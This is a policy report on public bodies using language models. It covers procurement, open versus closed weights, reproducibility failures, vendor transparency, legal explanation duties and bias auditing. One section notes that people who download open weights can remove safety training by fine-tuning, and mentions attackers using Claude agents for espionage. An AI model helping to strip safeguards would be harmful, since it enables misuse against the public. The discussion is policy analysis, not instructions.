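An agency that relies on procedures instead of inspection has to write them into the contract. *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (Brauneis and Goodman, 2018) found that meaningful transparency does not usually require a company to publish code it keeps secret, provided that governments keep records of what they wanted an algorithm to do and how they tested it, contractors tell the agency enough about how they built it, and courts treat trade secrecy as a limited exception. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) adds that contracts should require traceability, the ability to reconstruct a decision and attribute each step to a person or a system. If the contract is vague, the agency depends on the vendor's best efforts for explanations.

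The US government already buys models partly on these terms. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to disclose weights. Agencies must instead request an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask about system prompts, filters, bias tests and any changes a reseller has made. The office wants contracts to allow termination if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

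These rules are meant to check that models are truthful and politically neutral, so an agency could follow all of them and still be unable to explain a grant decision. Hickok (2026) criticised them for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. OMB acknowledges that when an agency buys through a reseller, the information available depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

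The bus ministry would need more specific terms. The vendor would have to keep the dated version available until the deadline for a legal challenge had passed, give notice of changes to filters, and let an auditor resubmit altered responses. The ministry would keep its own log of every prompt and answer. A national government might get those terms, but a town probably would not. San Jose could not even get Google to explain how it used the city's data. Staff may also start using AI through a cheap subscription or a donated tool, and *Fairness Theatre* warns that AI acquired this way can bypass review.

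Contracts can also keep vendors and institutions from sharing knowledge they both need. In the student-warning systems, the vendor knows the training data and what the software optimises, while the institution knows its students and its duties to them. *Fairness Theatre* argues that the contract prevents each side from using the other's knowledge in its decisions. Coglianese and Lehr, who otherwise have few objections to private contractors, insist that agencies need enough expertise of their own to ask the right questions. An agency that chose a hosted model because it had no experts is poorly equipped to ask them.

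Publishing a system does not guarantee scrutiny either. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used security software OpenSSL that went unnoticed for two and a half years, even though the code was public and thousands of experts worked with it. The UK playbook warns that even an open language model remains "mostly opaque".

*Accountable Algorithms* (2016) gives less support to either side. It argues that neither transparency alone nor testing only a system's inputs and outputs can secure basic procedural safeguards, and that designers have to build systems so that others can check them.

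### The objection to releasing the strongest weights

A separate argument against developers publishing weights is that nobody can recall them once people have copied them, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. This would apply even if no public body used the model.

A hosted model has two layers of protection against dangerous requests, such as one for help with a biological weapon. The developer has trained the model to refuse, and filters on the vendor's servers check the request and the answer. Someone who downloads the weights of an open model can run it without the filters and undo the training with a little fine-tuning. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, carries thousands of versions with the safeguards removed. Hundreds of such versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS appeared after its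 release. Licences offer little protection, because a developer can seldom enforce them against someone it cannot identify.

In 2025 Özcan and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as proof of safety. Criminals and spies misuse closed models too. CFG mentions an espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered, in which attackers used AI agents against major organisations. The agents ran on Anthropic's model, Claude. But Anthropic could see what the attackers were doing and close their accounts, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do.

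Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known recent statement of this concern on 27 July 2026, three days after the open letter. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones, had prompted the letter. Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a general ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

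Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, whether or not its weights are public. His second is that people will use strong models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights matter here because developers can hardly monitor a model after release and cannot withdraw it. He agrees with the signers that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. For example, he worries that a model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years.

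He therefore wants mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and would use the results to judge whether open release adds risk. He also supports limits on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation (training one model on another's answers). He concedes that the tests would have to be global to work, and so would need China's agreement. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the US government's own testing programme was still voluntary in August.

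Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate. It sells only closed models and was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, Kahn (2026) reported in August. Amodei denies trying to protect that business, and he opposed a ban that, as he pointed out, would have shielded American AI companies from competitors. Mandatory tests could still favour Anthropic. A hosted model can be tested with its filters on, but a careful tester of open weights has to assume that some users will remove the safeguards. The same model might therefore pass as a hosted service but fail if its weights were released. That could be the correct result on safety grounds, though it would also benefit Anthropic commercially.

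### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course called tiered release, in which a developer's freedom to publish a model depends on a risk assessment. Evaluators would measure what the model can do in specific threat scenarios, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute would lead work on risk thresholds. Developers could publish low-risk models freely but would need stronger evidence of safety for more capable ones.

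A model above the threshold might be shared only with researchers who have verified credentials, as UK Biobank's medical data is. Alternatively, it could stay on a controlled server where researchers can experiment without copying the weights. Some models might never be safe enough to share. The proposal does not require developers to withdraw existing models.

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-OSS is one example. In July 2025 the company delayed the release, fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan and colleagues object that under this standard each release makes the next one look less dangerous, and that no outsider oversaw the decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations, and a threshold that binds only some developers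 will not keep dangerous weights off the internet.

Experts would also have to agree on the threshold. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on biological risk, one from the US National Academies of Sciences and one from the research organisation RAND. Both found that making a biological weapon with AI still required substantial expertise, but they conveyed very different levels of urgency.

The restricted tiers may be the most useful part for public bodies. An auditor with access to a controlled server could run experiments on a closed model that a ministry uses, without the vendor publishing anything. Özcan and colleagues have researchers in mind, but a government could request the same access for its auditors.

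### Using weights that are already public

The case against releasing a model is not by itself a reason to avoid using one that anyone can already download. Suppose a developer publishes a model that can help with cyberattacks, and the bus ministry uses a copy to label letters. Attackers could download the model before the ministry did, and would still have it if the ministry deleted its copy. Amodei similarly writes that stopping American businesses from using open-weight models would not prevent attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. A ministry's good reasons for running GPT-OSS also do not show that OpenAI should publish its strongest model.

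The objection to releasing open weights extends to an agency that uses them only if its use makes further dangerous releases more likely. A free download probably has little effect, but a large contract might. CFG wants the EU to direct public purchasing, worth about €2 trillion a year, towards European developers of open-weight models so that they can survive commercially. It also suggests preferring products with published safety evaluations, which would let a government support open weights without paying for careless releases. A ministry that fine-tunes a model and publishes the result is itself a developer, so the objection applies to it directly.

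The ministry may still have good reasons to avoid a particular public model. The model might be easy to manipulate, or too willing to give dangerous advice in a public chatbot. The ministry can test for these risks in its own service before launch and reduce them by restricting what the model does. For example, if the model only labels letters about buses by theme, the public has little opportunity to ask it for dangerous information about viruses.

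## Whether results can be reproduced

Researchers have tested how stable language models are by sending identical text to the same model many times. Others have tried to repeat published studies that relied on closed models. Most of those attempts failed, though the original researchers' poor records were to blame at least as often as the vendors. Open-weight models gave stable answers only when the researchers also controlled the software and machines that ran them.

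### Three problems with studying a closed model

Michaelov and colleagues call their three obstacles the versioning problem, the credit assignment problem and the information restriction problem.

Researchers can assume an earlier result still applies to a model only if the model has not changed since. Vendors update their chat products regularly, have not always announced the changes, and may not give every customer an update at the same time. Some products also adapt to a user's past conversations, so two researchers can get different answers from what looks like the same system. When a vendor retires a version, nobody can repeat work done with it. Vendors could solve most of this by letting customers choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period and giving assurances that outsiders can trust. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no vendor that did all three.

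The credit assignment problem is that a researcher cannot tell which part of a hosted system produced a result. If a hosted system gets a difficult sum right, the model may have worked it out, or the vendor's software may have passed it to a calculator. Similarly, one company's product may label bus complaints better than another's because of a hidden system prompt or filter. If the versions stay fixed, a researcher can still compare the two products, but cannot say whose model is better or why. Customers cannot reliably solve this problem without the vendor's help.

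Information restriction means that a closed model typically returns only text, without the probabilities behind it. An official could ask the model how close the dialysis response came to the label "isolation", but the number in its reply might not match the probabilities the model computed. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater to use instead. To test a model's grasp of the physical world, a researcher would check whether it gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water" as the filling. Neither word is likely to be the model's first choice, so its text output cannot show which of the two has the higher probability. Some vendors return probabilities for the few most likely tokens.

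Michaelov and colleagues use the three problems to work out which kinds of research a closed model can support.

| Aim of the research | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task (an existence proof) | Yes | Yes |
| Produce candidate solutions that people can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the versioning problem is solved | Yes |
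| Compare models | Only if the versioning and credit assignment problems are solved | Yes |
| Explain a model's behaviour from its outputs | Only if all three problems are solved | Yes |
| Explain it from the model's internal workings | No | Sometimes; it may also take the training data or code |

A single success is enough to show that a model can do something, even if it fails the next day. Mathematicians can use a closed model to look for a proof because they check the proof itself. Michaelov and colleagues also accept closed models in research on how AI affects people, because such research should generally test the products people use. One dangerous answer from a popular chatbot establishes a possible harm, even if no one can reproduce the answer.

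The table covers research about models, whereas the ministry wants to learn about bus passengers. The ministry's labels are closest to the verifiable solutions in the second row, because people can check them against the responses. People cannot check the grant score of 61 this way, so the ministry has to show that the model scores applications consistently, which is a claim about the model.

Michaelov and colleagues also reject the argument that researchers should choose a closed model because it has the best reported scores, since a score describes the system on the day someone tested it. This objection is weaker for a ministry that tests two models on its own letters and labels the rest that week, because the test results have to hold only until the job is finished.

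### The 2023 ChatGPT study

The best-known evidence of a hosted model changing is from 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. One task was to say whether a number was prime. According to Michaelov and colleagues, performance on this task differed by up to 60% between versions. Many people took the study as proof that ChatGPT was getting worse.

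The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the numbers in the original test were all prime. On such a list, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "not prime" scores 0%, though neither can recognise a prime number. Both would score 50% on a balanced list. They argued that the updates had mainly changed the models' usual answer, so the test had detected a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability.

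Their criticism undermines the claim of decline but makes little difference to someone trying to reproduce a result. If an update moved borderline responses from "access to healthcare" to "isolation", the ministry's totals would change even if the new version was just as capable. Nobody can rerun the 2023 comparison in full, because OpenAI has withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions.

### Repeating published studies

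In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 85 articles from two leading software-engineering conferences held in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data, but the team got only five working. They ran each of the five up to 30 times, or until the cost reached $500, and checked whether the published figures fell within the middle 95% of their own results. They fully reproduced none, partly reproduced two and could not reproduce three.

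The largest gap was in a study of GPT-4's ability to translate computer programs. The original article reported that 79.9% of translations from Python worked. In 15 new runs, the middle 95% of results lay between 46% and 55%. The article had not specified the version of GPT-4, so no one can tell whether the model had changed or the two teams had done something differently.

Even the partial successes are less reassuring than they sound. In a study of how well GPT-3.5 finds security flaws, the published precision (the share of its warnings that were right) was 75.2% for one set-up. This counted as reproducible because it fell within the range of the new runs, which was 50% to 82%. With a range that wide, a single run could have supported very different conclusions about the method.

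Vendors caused only some of these failures. Six of the 18 studies had missing files, six had problems with the versions of supporting software, and five had faults in their code. Withdrawn models affected at least four, and Angermeir and colleagues call withdrawal the only cause specific to commercial models. In ten of the 18 studies, the researchers also made vendors' changes harder to trace by not naming the exact model version in their code. The analysis had no comparison group of studies that used open weights, so it cannot show how many failures open weights would have prevented.

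Researchers who run open-weight models themselves keep poor records too. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) covers 9,018 such papers from major AI conferences between 2023 and 2025, identified by a language model, with samples checked by hand. Three-quarters of the papers linked to code or a project page. But of the 6,098 that linked directly to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, 460 linked to pages that were deleted, empty or without code, and another 1,778 did not specify the software environment. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gaps across 640 papers, with modest improvement in recent years.

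### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Identical requests can get different answers even at temperature 0, where the software always chooses the highest-scoring token rather than picking one at random. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round as they go, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total.

Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and scores the label "access to healthcare" by adding 2.00 and four small contributions of 0.004 each. If it starts with 2.00, each addition gives 2.004, which rounds back to 2.00, so the final score is 2.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.016, and the total of 2.016 rounds to 2.02. If the label "isolation" scores 2.01, the computer chooses "isolation" in the first case and "access to healthcare" in the second.

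BF16, a common number format for running language models, keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, and a model performs billions of additions for every token.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains why the order of the additions changes. A server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the additions depends on the size of the batch. The label on the dialysis sentence can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many engineers had assumed that the order changes because a processor's parallel parts finish at slightly different moments and add their results as they arrive. Thinking Machines Lab found that this hardly ever happens when a language model produces text, and that repeating exactly the same work gives an identical result.

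To measure the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's place of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Each new token depends on the ones before it, so once two answers differ they tend to diverge further, and a page of reasoning has more room for this than a short label.

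Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the calculations so that they added numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the best version of the fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding a similar mode to SGLang, a program that an institution can run on its own server.

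The fix does not guarantee the same answer on a different type of processor. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small open-weight models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In the 16-bit number format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. Models that answered without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points. In one example, the probabilities for the next word were about 50% for "know" and 44% for "have" in one run, but 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have" in another.

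Using 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven digits, removed nearly all the variation. Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit arithmetic for anyone who relies on a single run at temperature 0. Otherwise, they advise running the model several times at a higher temperature and reporting the spread.

The program that runs the weights can affect results even more than the processor does. Pape and colleagues gave five open-weight models the same prompts on the same processor and changed only the program. One small reasoning model solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems on the reference program and 61.9% on Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Two of Ollama's defaults explained most of the gap. It inserted an extra token at the start of the prompt, and it penalised the model for repeating words, which hurts step-by-step calculation. Turning off only the penalty raised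 the score by nearly 12 points.

A Qwen model with 30 billion weights was less sensitive, and its scores on the same problems differed by less than 0.1 points across the programs. An institution can correct a bad default once it knows about it. After Pape and colleagues corrected the defaults, smaller differences remained, but they did not consistently favour any program.

### Open weights on other people's machines

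Reproducibility matters to political scientists because they use language models much as the bus ministry does. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that Barrie, Palmer and Spirling advised them in 2025 to prefer open-weight, locally versioned models. Barrie and two other colleagues have since tested what happens when researchers use open-weight models but don't keep local versions of them.

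Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, asked models to classify the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos. They repeated the request 100 times for each sentence, using eight models from 33 hosting companies through OpenRouter, which by default spreads requests across several hosts to keep the service available. They also ran five model configurations on their own hardware, which brought the total to about one million classifications.

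Through OpenRouter, between 26% and 92% of sentences got the same label every time, depending on the model. All sentences got the same label every time on the researchers' own hardware at temperature 0.

Getting 100 identical labels is a demanding standard. If each request had a 1% chance of returning an unusual label, only about 37% of sentences would pass (0.99 to the power of 100), so a low pass rate can come from a fairly small error rate. At that same 1% rate, however, two runs of the bus ministry's job would disagree on about 2,000 of the 100,000 labels.

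Switching between hosts explained only part of the variation. For five of the eight models, most of the variation occurred between requests to the same host, so a ministry could not solve the problem by staying with one host. Michaelov and colleagues were therefore too optimistic in saying that hosted open-weight models resolve the versioning problem.

Differences between hosts can also lean in one direction, which distorts totals more than random error does. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS judged whether evidence pointed one way or conflicted. The model received the same prompts at temperature 0 through two hosting routes, and its verdicts matched in 217 of 279 cases (78%). On the second route, 28 verdicts changed from a definite answer to "conflicting", and only five changed the other way. If a ministry's labels shifted like that, the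 errors would not cancel out in the published count. The test covered only one model on two routes, so it does not show how common such shifts are.

Poor hosting has already damaged at least one published finding. A July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *not pinning your openrouter provider*, describes a 2025 conference paper by Arun Jose, which reported that some reasoning models write illegible reasoning. A blogger who revisited the work found that different hosts of the same model produced text of very different legibility, even though they appeared to use the same numerical precision. Jose conceded that bad hosting had contaminated the results. Commenters criticised the post for relying on an AI model to survey other projects, but that criticism does not affect Jose's concession. The post also points out that paying more does not guarantee better hosting. For one Llama model, the most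 expensive host used a lower precision than a cheaper one.

Premise 4 of the case for open weights therefore needs both public weights and control of the machines. A ministry could also get much of that control by renting a processor and installing its own software, as one commenter on the post does.

Higton and colleagues got their perfect result by repeating the task on their own equipment. The results of Yuan and colleagues suggest that a university that reran the ministry's job on different processors could still get some different labels. The ministry can reasonably promise that it could rerun its own job exactly, as long as it keeps the machine, the software and the batches the same. Before promising that a critic elsewhere would get identical labels, it would have to test the job on other machines.

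### Pinned versions, saved outputs and open baselines

Defenders of closed models can answer that researchers do not need the weights if they use a dated version, save everything the model returns, and repeat the work with an open-weight model.

Using a dated, or pinned, version of a model helps most with short projects, since vendors eventually withdraw old versions. OpenAI promises not to change a pinned model in ways that affect its outputs, but Angermeir and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown how well this promise holds in practice. Even if it does hold, batching can still make the answers vary. The same model can also behave differently on different cloud services. One commenter on the LessWrong post tried a test prompt on Claude and got the right answer every time through Amazon's service, but only about 70% of the time through Anthropic's. A single prompt is weak evidence,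 but it is a reason to record the cloud service as well as the model version.

*Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World* argues that commercial models pose much the same problem as the licensed software and online computing services that economists already use, and that researchers can preserve the outputs as data. Saved outputs are enough for some checks, such as the campaign group's recount, which needs only the responses and labels. But they cannot show whether a second run would have given different totals, or what score the village hall would have got under a different name.

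Saved output is especially useful when the model writes the analysis instead of labelling text. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six closed models to write code to analyse a Canadian province's records of government appointments. They made 480 attempts, ten for each combination of model, prompt style and temperature. Identical settings often led to different results, even at temperature 0, because the code sorted records and handled missing values differently. Most of the analyses found no significant trend, as a human analyst had, but a few indicated one.

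An agency in this position can keep the code and rerun it without the model. Readers can also see how the code handled missing values and disagree with that choice. Cui and Alexander recommend repeating the whole process several times with models from at least two companies, since one saved analysis can be reproducible and still be unusual.

An open baseline means running an open-weight model on the same data as the closed model and publishing both sets of results. This is more practical than it was a few years ago. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, 2026) compared local and commercial models on 34 classification tasks from political science, such as identifying a text's topic or stance. The commercial models' advantage was clearest on the more complex tasks.

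If the bus ministry reaches the same conclusion with both models, a critic can later rerun the open one to see how much depended on the vendor. If the conclusions differ, the ministry learns before publication that its result depends on the choice of model. The open baseline has to run in a controlled environment, or it will have the problem Higton and colleagues found. It also cannot explain an individual grant decision that the closed model produced.

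Together, the three precautions are probably enough for the consultation, but not for the grant scores or for research about the closed model itself.

### Repeatable results can still be wrong

Repeatability means getting the same answer again, while validity means that the answer measures what it is supposed to measure. Running an open-weight model on a controlled machine can make its results repeatable, but it does not make them more valid. For example, a model that labelled every response "cost to the taxpayer" would be perfectly repeatable but useless.

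In labour economics, for example, researchers estimate how exposed each occupation is to AI by asking a language model to rate how far AI could help with its tasks. They then compare labour-market outcomes for more and less exposed workers. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three frontier models the same tasks and the most widely used scoring instructions. The highest average exposure score was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57%.

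The choice of model also changed the economic conclusions. The estimated effect on counties was negative and statistically significant with scores from one model, but positive and not significant with scores from another. The size of the estimated effect on individual workers varied 2.4-fold.

If all three models had open weights and ran on a fixed machine, an economist could reproduce each result to the last digit, but at least two of the three averages would still be wrong. Rerunning a model cannot reveal an error that it makes every time. Comparing models can show that at least one is wrong, but agreement between them is only weak evidence of accuracy, since models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes.

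The ministry therefore needs labels from people who have not seen the model's answers. The Department for Transport's tool scored lower when compared with labels from such people than with labels from reviewers who had started from its output. People also disagree about themes, so staff should label some responses twice to see how much agreement a model could reasonably achieve.

### What journals and reviewers should ask for

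Most recommendations for researchers combine a preference for open models with better reporting. McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, urge psychologists to prioritise open models and standardise how they report model use. Michaelov and colleagues go further. They want reviewers to be able to reject a paper that draws conclusions from a closed model without dealing with the three problems, and they suggest that editors require a checklist. They knew of no journal or conference policy on studying closed models, except that one reviewing service in computational linguistics tells reviewers not to demand them as baselines.

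Reporting rules are more urgent than a preference for open models, which would not have helped readers of the papers that never named the software running the weights. Pape and colleagues want the requirements to depend on how much the researcher controls. Researchers who run the model themselves should report the whole set-up. Those who use a hosted service should report whatever the provider discloses, repeat important tests and describe the results as valid for the date of testing. Pape and colleagues also ask vendors to return a system fingerprint, a code that changes when the system behind the model does, and ask developers to offer a slower mode that always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

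### A record for the ministry

The table applies this advice to the bus consultation. It includes the raw responses, which Higton and colleagues tell researchers to report, and adds checks on repeatability and accuracy.

| What to keep | Hosted model | Open weights on the ministry's hardware |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Vendor, exact dated version, dates of use and any system fingerprint | Exact release, a stored copy of the weights, and a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does) |
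| The serving environment | Cloud service, known filters and notices of changes; with a routing service, the host that answered each request | Program and version, all settings including defaults, numerical precision, processors and batch size |
| The instructions | Every prompt, the approved list of themes and the settings sent | The same, plus the template that turns the prompt into the model's input |
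| Each response | The raw request and answer, the time, any retries, the final label and any change by staff | The same, plus the probability of each label |
| Repeatability | A sample labelled again on several days | The same sample labelled again, and once on a different machine |
| Accuracy | Labels from staff who had not seen the model's answers | The same |

The repeatability check can be small. If two runs disagree on 20 of 1,000 responses, the ministry can tell readers that roughly 2% of its labels might change in a rerun, and check whether the changes favour any theme. A ministry that used a closed model should run its open baseline while the original version of the closed model is still available, so that it can investigate any disagreement. The full record will contain personal information from the responses, so the ministry will have to restrict access to some of it.

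Someone should also try to use the record before the ministry relies on it. Angermeir and colleagues looked at 16 papers that had earned an official badge for reusable code and data. About a year after the award, half of them had missing files, code that did not run or inadequate instructions. The ministry could give its record to a colleague who had not worked on the consultation and ask them to reproduce the labels on 1,000 responses without help from the original team.

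## Whether a public body can explain and audit its decisions

A ministry that can rerun its model must still explain the result to the people affected and let others check it. Some of the information the ministry needs to do this belongs to the company that built the model.

### What vendors disclose

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have scored major developers on how much information they publish. The latest edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), covers 13 companies. Each company gets one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses, such as a model's size or the licences on its training data. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last at 14.

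The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) was 17 points lower than in 2024, but the researchers had made several indicators stricter and added new companies, so the fall probably overstates how much behaviour changed. Companies did become less cooperative, with only 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report on themselves, down from 74% a year earlier. The researchers gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. They disclose that Klyman took a job at Google, one of the companies they scored, after the scores were final.

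The five developers of open-weight models scored higher for transparency than the eight developers of closed ones, overall and in every broad area, but IBM alone contributes 19 points to the open-weight average. Alibaba scored 26 and DeepSeek 32, and Meta also finished in the bottom half. An agency that downloads Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama is therefore dealing with one of the more secretive developers. It can still find the model's size and architecture in the files, though not where the training data came from. Amazon, Google and OpenAI, by contrast, earned no points for basic information about their models.

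The scores are also a year old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models they cover, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced. More recently, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warned that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly direct companies to disclose information privately. This may give regulators more information, but it will not help a claimant's lawyer learn more.

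### What the law asks of public bodies

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making deals with vendor secrecy most directly. It applies to most federal departments when software makes an administrative decision about someone or helps an official make one. The grant scores would fall under such a rule, but the bus consultation probably would not. A department that uses proprietary components must obtain and keep every released version. The government must also retain the right to test those components for an audit, an investigation or a court case, and to let outsiders test them, with safeguards against disclosure.

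A department using a hosted closed model would struggle to meet the duty to keep every version, because the vendor never delivers the model. With an open-weight model, the department could meet that duty by storing the download. The directive also requires departments to explain decisions to the people affected, in more detail when the impact is greater. It sorts systems into four impact levels, and a person must make the final decision at the top two.

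The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires much less. Central government departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. The record names the responsible team and describes the tool's purpose, model, data, risks and human review. The standard gives nobody a right to test the tool or to have their own case explained. Records can also contain errors. DSIT, for example, entered an interface date as Consult's model version.

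The EU's AI Act classifies systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. It places several duties on an authority that deploys one, none of which requires holding the model's weights. The authority must assign competent staff to oversee the system, assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use, register the use, and tell the people concerned. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, though many appeals take much longer. Anyone significantly affected by a resulting decision can demand from the authority a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

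Those duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*National Law Review*, July 2026).

European data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation when a decision is fully automated. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, in terms she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company thought an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show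 the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh her interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

### Two American cases about secret scores

American courts faced secret vendor scores before public bodies used language models, and two well-known cases came out differently.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, teachers challenged EVAAS scores, which estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. The school district used low scores as grounds for dismissal. SAS, the company that calculated them, kept its code secret even from the district, which did not check the results. An error in the data or the code could lead to a teacher's dismissal, and correcting one teacher's score could change everyone else's because the scores depended on one another. In 2017 a federal court rejected some of the teachers' claims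 but allowed their procedural due process claim to go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores.

The judge did not think the teachers were entitled to SAS's secrets. If they won, the remedy would be to stop the district from using secret scores to dismiss teachers. The case settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

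In *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin court allowed judges to consider a risk score calculated by a secret method, but not to use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Sentencing reports that include such a score must warn judges that the company that produces it does not reveal how it weighs the factors, and that studies have questioned whether such scores treat minority offenders fairly.

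The two rulings can be reconciled because the Houston score could decide the outcome and nobody outside SAS could verify it, while the Wisconsin score was supposed to be one consideration among several and the defendant could check the facts behind it. A benefits office that lets a model decide who gets paid quickly is closer to the Houston case, unless an officer reads the file and can overrule the model.

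Open weights are also less useful for auditing a language model than the code and data would be for auditing EVAAS. EVAAS applied a statistical formula, so an expert with the code and data could recalculate a teacher's score and find a mistake. Recalculating a language model's label shows only that the model produced it, so an auditor has to test the model to find mistakes.

### Auditing a benefits-triage model

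Suppose a benefits office uses a language model to sort disability claims. The model labels each file "fast track", which usually leads to a decision within two weeks, or "full review", which takes three months. A charity alleges that the model delays claims from people who used an interpreter.

The auditor first reruns past cases with one attribute changed. She takes 2,000 files from people who did not use an interpreter, copies each one with the interpreter answer changed to "yes", and submits both versions. The label stays the same in 1,920 pairs. In 60, the altered file moves from fast track to full review, and in 20 it moves the other way. If the interpreter answer made no difference, the 80 changes should split roughly 40 to 40, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 (half the square root of 80). A count of 60 is more than four standard deviations above 40, so chance is a poor explanation.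 Changing the answer to "yes" moves a net 40 of the 2,000 claims, or 2%, to the slower queue.

Michaelov and colleagues point out that language models are extremely sensitive to small differences in their prompts, so she also needs a control, such as changing the reference number on the same files. If that moves as many claims to full review, the charity has found that the model is unreliable, not that it treats interpreters as a warning sign.

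The test can also miss bias, because changing one line leaves other clues in place, such as a surname, an address or the phrasing of a translated statement. A model that reacted to those clues would give both versions of the file the same result and appear fair.

Token probabilities reveal effects that are too small to change most labels. Suppose the interpreter line lowers the probability of "fast track" for one claim from 90% to 80%. The label stays the same, but the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 4 to 1. The same proportional change in odds would lower a borderline claim from 60% to 40% and move it to the slower queue. Officers can also use the probabilities to identify borderline claims that deserve a second look.

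If a vendor does not return probabilities, the auditor can submit the same file 100 times at temperature 1 and count the labels. This estimates the probabilities with a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, at 100 times the cost. She may have to do the same with an open-weight model if it writes out its reasoning before answering. That reasoning usually determines the label, so the label's probability will be close to 0% or 100% even for a claim that could have received either label.

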